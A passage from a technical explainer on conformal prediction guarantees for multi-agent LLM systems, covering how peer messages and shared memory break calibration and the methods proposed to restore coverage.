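Wrong actions stayed far below the budget everywhere. But every budget exceeds the error rate of a system that always acts, so at these settings the guarantee allows more errors than having no safeguard would cause. Wang and colleagues treat the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as signs of too little calibration data, not as settings for real use. A 38% budget for MMLU-Pro would also be hard to defend.

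At a fixed budget of 15%, the system acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, with 98.0% accuracy, and on 74.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions, with 98.5% accuracy. It didn't act on any questions in the other four benchmarks.

Unlike Conformal Social Choice, the method also bounds the error rate among the questions it acts on. For MMLU-Pro at the 15% budget, this bound is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03/0.298, or about 22%. The actual error rate was 2%.

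Simple thresholds did about as well as Conformal Social Choice. When the researchers tuned a probability cut-off and a trained classifier to act about as often as the method, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points on the four benchmarks they compared. The method adds a way to turn a budget chosen in advance into a stopping rule. Its results varied between subjects. When the researchers recomputed the budget for each MMLU-Pro subject, the budget for law was 80%, and only 73% of the answers the system acted on were right.

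A developer who can run all four rounds gets a better guarantee from the fixed-round version of Conformal Social Choice than from Budgeted Act-or-Defer. In the final MMLU-Pro round at the 5% error level, about 59% of the sets contained a single answer, and wrong single answers made up 2.6% of all questions. The 5% limit on wrong actions requires only exchangeability. Budgeted Act-or-Defer needs stronger assumptions. At a 15% budget, it acts on half as many questions and saves little computation, since the debates last 3.5 rounds on average.

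## Calibrated alone, used among other agents: when the guarantee lapses

Conformal Social Choice sets its thresholds on complete debates, so they already reflect the agents' influence on one another. Developers often calibrate an agent by itself instead. This is simpler, and a company that supplies the agent to others may have no choice. The agent then joins a system where it reads other agents' answers before giving its own. Even if the questions are of the same kind, these messages can change the probabilities the agent assigns to its answers.

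### How coverage falls when the questions stay the same

Suppose a developer calibrates the search agent alone for 90% coverage and then tries it on 1,000 new questions, once alone and once with messages from other agents:

| | Covered with messages | Not covered with messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered alone | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Not covered alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

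The messages remove 120 correct answers from the prediction sets and add 20, so coverage falls from 90% to 80%. With the earlier threshold of 0.85, a set includes every year with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, when the agent works alone, it gives the correct year, 1987, a probability of 0.25, so the set includes it. After the agent reads two messages giving the year as 1978, that probability falls to 0.08 and the set no longer includes 1987.

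The rank argument fails here because the calibration scores come from an agent that received no messages, while the new score comes from an agent that did. The proof needs the scores to be exchangeable, so exchangeable questions aren't enough.

Coverage can also rise. If the messages are mostly right and push only 20 right answers out of the sets while bringing in 60, coverage reaches 94%. The solo calibration doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall, and the property manager can't tell from the sets, because a set that has lost the right year looks like any other.

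### How often models follow their peers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured how peers' answers change a model's own. They used four small open-weight models from 2024 and 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading short messages from six simulated peers. The messages, such as "I go with (B)", gave no reasons.

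In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other two conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The table shows how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and a wrong answer to the right one:

| Model | Right to wrong, mixed peers | Right to wrong, all peers wrong | Wrong to right, mixed peers | Wrong to right, all peers right |
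|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All models | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with mixed peers, peers who were unanimously wrong raised harmful changes by 47 points, while peers who were unanimously right raised helpful changes by only 19.

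The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. In the baseline with mixed peers, the right answer already has the most votes, which keeps harmful changes low and helpful ones high. Comparing the unanimous conditions directly gives 62.9% and 51.5%, and Qwen followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, and that an answer without reasoning may be enough to cause doubt but not to explain a solution.

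For calibration, the differences between models matter more than the asymmetry. Peers that unanimously gave a wrong answer misled Gemma on 18% of the questions it had answered correctly and Qwen on 96%, so a developer can't apply a correction measured on one model to another.

Even messages without an answer had an effect. When all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral and Llama still changed about 44% of their answers, compared with 7% for Qwen and 9% for Gemma. Some of these changes may come from the models answering the same question twice.

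When peers agree on a wrong answer, a model that began with a different wrong answer may also switch to theirs. This happened on 57% of the questions the model had first got wrong. An orchestrator that later counts agreeing agents would then get a higher count without any new evidence.

Role labels such as "team leader" had a smaller effect. With mixed peers, adding one label raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6%. In another test, models moved towards the labelled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when five peers had labels than when one did, whether that answer was right or wrong. But the labelled peers all gave one answer and the unlabelled ones the opposite, so the number of votes for that answer grew with the number of labels, and the test can't separate the two effects.

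The experiment used scripted peers, whereas real agents usually give reasons, which could make them more persuasive or easier to refute. It also counted changed answers, which do not always mean lost coverage, because a right answer can stay in a prediction set after it stops being the model's first choice. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured coverage and found it well below target when peers agreed on a wrong answer.

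### A bound on the lost coverage

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on how much coverage a conformal method can lose. The limit depends on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

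Let S be the list of all n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the ith calibration score have traded places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ distance(S, Sⁱ)

If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the scores are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the swapped calibration score and the new score.

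In the example with 1,000 questions, the right answer's score is below the threshold in 90% of cases when the agent works alone and 80% when it receives messages, so d is at least 0.10. If d is exactly 0.10, the bound allows coverage to drop by 19 points (0.20 − 0.01), which guarantees only 71% coverage.

A simpler bound is tighter here. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) considers calibration cases that all come from one distribution and a new case that comes from another. The loss of coverage is then at most d, so the bound is 80%, which equals the actual coverage in the example.

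Total variation can still be far too pessimistic, because it counts differences that don't affect coverage. Coverage depends only on how often a score falls at or below a threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) therefore uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of such events. In one of its examples, the older bound allows a coverage loss approaching 2, even though coverage can't fall by more than 1. The new bound still supports a method with 90% coverage in large samples.

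None of these bounds is easy to use during operation. Calculating d requires the distribution of the right answers' scores in the deployed system, and a developer with enough labelled runs to estimate that could use them to set a new threshold instead. Comparing only the questions would miss the change in scores, because the questions are the same in both settings and their distance is 0.

### Weighting for a known change in the inputs

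Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to keep the full guarantee when the inputs change in a known way. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Each calibration case gets a weight:

weight = probability of this input in use / probability of this input in calibration

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration buildings are in the city centre and 20 are farm buildings, but half of the new questions are about farm buildings. Each city case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each farm case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the score at which the weighted share of calibration cases reaches 90%. The calculation also includes the new case, with its own weight and an infinite score, which corresponds to the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

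Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 64 instead of 100 here.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%. When they estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, coverage was 91.0%. But the inputs had only five numerical features, and estimating these ratios for free text is much harder.

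The method doesn't help an agent that we calibrated alone. If the input is only the question, every ratio is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. If the input includes the messages, there is nothing to give more weight to, because no case in the calibration set has messages.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that the standard method also assumes the new distribution is fixed in advance. It distinguishes this from feedback shift, where the new distribution depends on the data already drawn. Agents that react to one another's outputs are closer to feedback shift.

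### Why no method can cover every individual case

Without further assumptions, a developer cannot avoid the problem by seeking a guarantee that holds for each input, including its messages. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that, if the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee for a numerical quantity must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The intervals must be this wide because the data could always behave differently at exactly that input.

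Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to calibrate for 99% coverage overall. The sets then miss the answer to an average of 10 questions in 1,000, and even if all 10 fall in one group of 100, that group still has 90% coverage. The researchers prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group and every distribution.

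Guarantees for groups that the developer names in advance remain possible. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow these groups to overlap and prove that coverage in each lies between 1 − alpha and

1 − alpha + number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group)

With 999 calibration cases and five groups, coverage exceeds the 90% target by at most 1 percentage point for a group that contains half of the cases. For a group with 5% of the cases, coverage may be anywhere from 90% to 100%, so the sets may be larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method removes this excess.

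For an agent in a team, useful groups might be "no messages", "messages that agree" and "messages that disagree". The second group mixes runs where the peers are right with runs where they are wrong. Suppose the peers are right in 90% of these runs and wrong in 10%, and coverage is 97% when they are right and 30% when they are wrong. Average coverage is then 90%. If the peers later become wrong in 20% of these runs, coverage falls to 84%, although the agent behaves exactly as before in each case.

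The developer can't separate the two during a run without knowing the right answer. But *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows groups that depend on the answer, which suggests a solution. Suppose all peers say 1978. The system tests 1978 against calibration runs where the peers agreed on the right answer, and every other year against runs where they agreed on a wrong one. If the right answers in the second kind of run often had probabilities as low as 0.03, the prediction set has to keep any year other than 1978 with at least that probability.

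Coverage then reaches 90% even among runs where the peers agree on a wrong answer, however often these occur, provided the agent reacts to wrong agreement as it did during calibration. The sets will be large whenever the peers agree, and the developer needs enough labelled runs with a shared error to set the second threshold.

### What changes in a system of agents

A new prompt or a new version of the model changes the scores on every question, so the old calibration no longer applies, and reweighting the questions can't repair it. If a provider updates a model without notice, the guarantee can lapse even if the model's users change nothing.

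Adding an agent to a team changes what the other agents read. If a new search agent writes longer or more confident messages, the analyst's scores can shift even if the developer leaves the analyst unchanged. The company that certified the analyst may not know about the new agent.

Feedback causes a shift that grows during a run. Suppose the analyst asks the search agent to confirm that the building "needs the inspection", and the search agent then looks mainly for pages that support an early date. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, each reading its neighbours' previous outputs. Jamshidi used a measure from epidemiology to estimate how many further adoptions each false claim caused. The figure was 1.08 without a defence and 1.21 when a few agents had many connections. Values above 1 mean that false claims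 keep spreading, so a threshold calibrated on the first round may not hold in the fifth.

Shared memory links otherwise separate runs. If the search agent saves the wrong year for a building, the agents start from that error on every later question about the building. Later runs also have more stored material to read, so run 1 and run 500 aren't interchangeable even if nobody changes the agents. A developer can freeze the memory during calibration and use, but then the agents stop learning from completed tasks.

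### Calibrating on the deployed system

The most direct fix is to collect labelled runs from the system with the same agents, prompts and memory it will have in use. The messages in these runs will contain errors about as often as they will in use. This restores the ordinary guarantee, but any change to an agent requires new labelled runs, as with PASC.

A developer with many old cases and few new ones can combine them. Barber and colleagues' bound also allows each calibration case to have a weight between 0 and 1, provided that the weights don't depend on the data. Suppose there are 500 cases from the agent alone, with d = 0.10, and 50 from the deployed system:

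| Weight of each solo case | Largest possible loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 points |
| 0.1 | 9 points |
| 0 | 0 points |

If the old cases get a weight of 0, only the 50 new cases remain. By the Beta law, the realised coverage from them has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the threshold may be noticeably too loose or too strict. Small weights are a compromise when the old cases differ only slightly from the new ones. Weights can also favour recent runs over old ones if a system drifts slowly. Barber and colleagues used such weights on Australian electricity data and kept coverage near 90% during a long period in which the unweighted method fell far below it.

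### Recalibrating after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level after every case instead of estimating the shift:

new level = old level + γ × (alpha − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With alpha = 0.1 and their value of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.0955, which makes the next set larger. If the set contained the right answer, the level rises to 0.1005 instead. Halving the level takes about 11 misses in a row. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the set sizes less stable.

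The method needs no assumption about the data at all. Starting from a level of 0.1, the share of misses over T cases differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 181/T

After 1,000 cases, this guarantee still allows a miss rate of up to 28%. After 10,000 cases, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. In tests on stock prices, coverage stayed close to 90% even where the fixed method failed badly, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

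The guarantee covers only the average over the stream. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, but notes that the usual extensions do not apply if the shift is unknown and arbitrarily large. As with marginal coverage, misses can still be frequent on obscure buildings.

The greater difficulty for agents is that every update needs the right answer to the previous question. With stock prices, that answer arrives the next day, but the property manager may learn a building's true age months later or never. Labels that arrive only when an owner complains are also a biased sample. If the manager updates only on these, the level will fall until the sets contain nearly every year.

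### Longer sets and a separate solo answer

A developer who knows an upper limit on the shift can allow for it when calibrating. If the total variation distance between the score distributions with and without messages is at most 0.05, calibrating the agent alone for 95% coverage guarantees 90% in the team. This makes the answer sets larger for all questions, including those the messages don't affect. If the limit were 0.10, the same guarantee would require calibrating for 100%, and the sets would contain every possible answer.

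The search agent can also answer each question once before it reads any messages. The solo threshold remains valid for this answer as long as the questions are like those used in calibration. If the discussion favours a year outside the solo set, the system can add that year without lowering coverage. This takes an extra model call, and the other agents' knowledge doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee fails if other agents reword the question before the search agent sees it.

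### Checking messages against sources

Qu and colleagues recommend treating a peer's answer as a claim to check against the evidence rather than as a vote. In their experiment, general instructions to think harder were a poor substitute because they mostly made the models more reluctant to change their answers. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes from 64% to 37% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but also made the models less likely to accept a right one. Asking them to reconsider at the end reduced harmful changes to 41%, but helpful changes when peers were unanimously right also fell, from 53% to 33%.

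Jamshidi tested a defence that checks claims against external information, gives less weight to unreliable agents and isolates the worst ones. It lowered the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. These figures are for all three measures together, so they don't show how much the checks alone contributed.

Each check takes time, and it may confirm the same misprint unless it uses a different source from the one the agents used. A check can reduce the number of wrong messages, but it doesn't by itself restore a coverage guarantee. The developer has to calibrate with the check in place, because the check's results change what the agents read.
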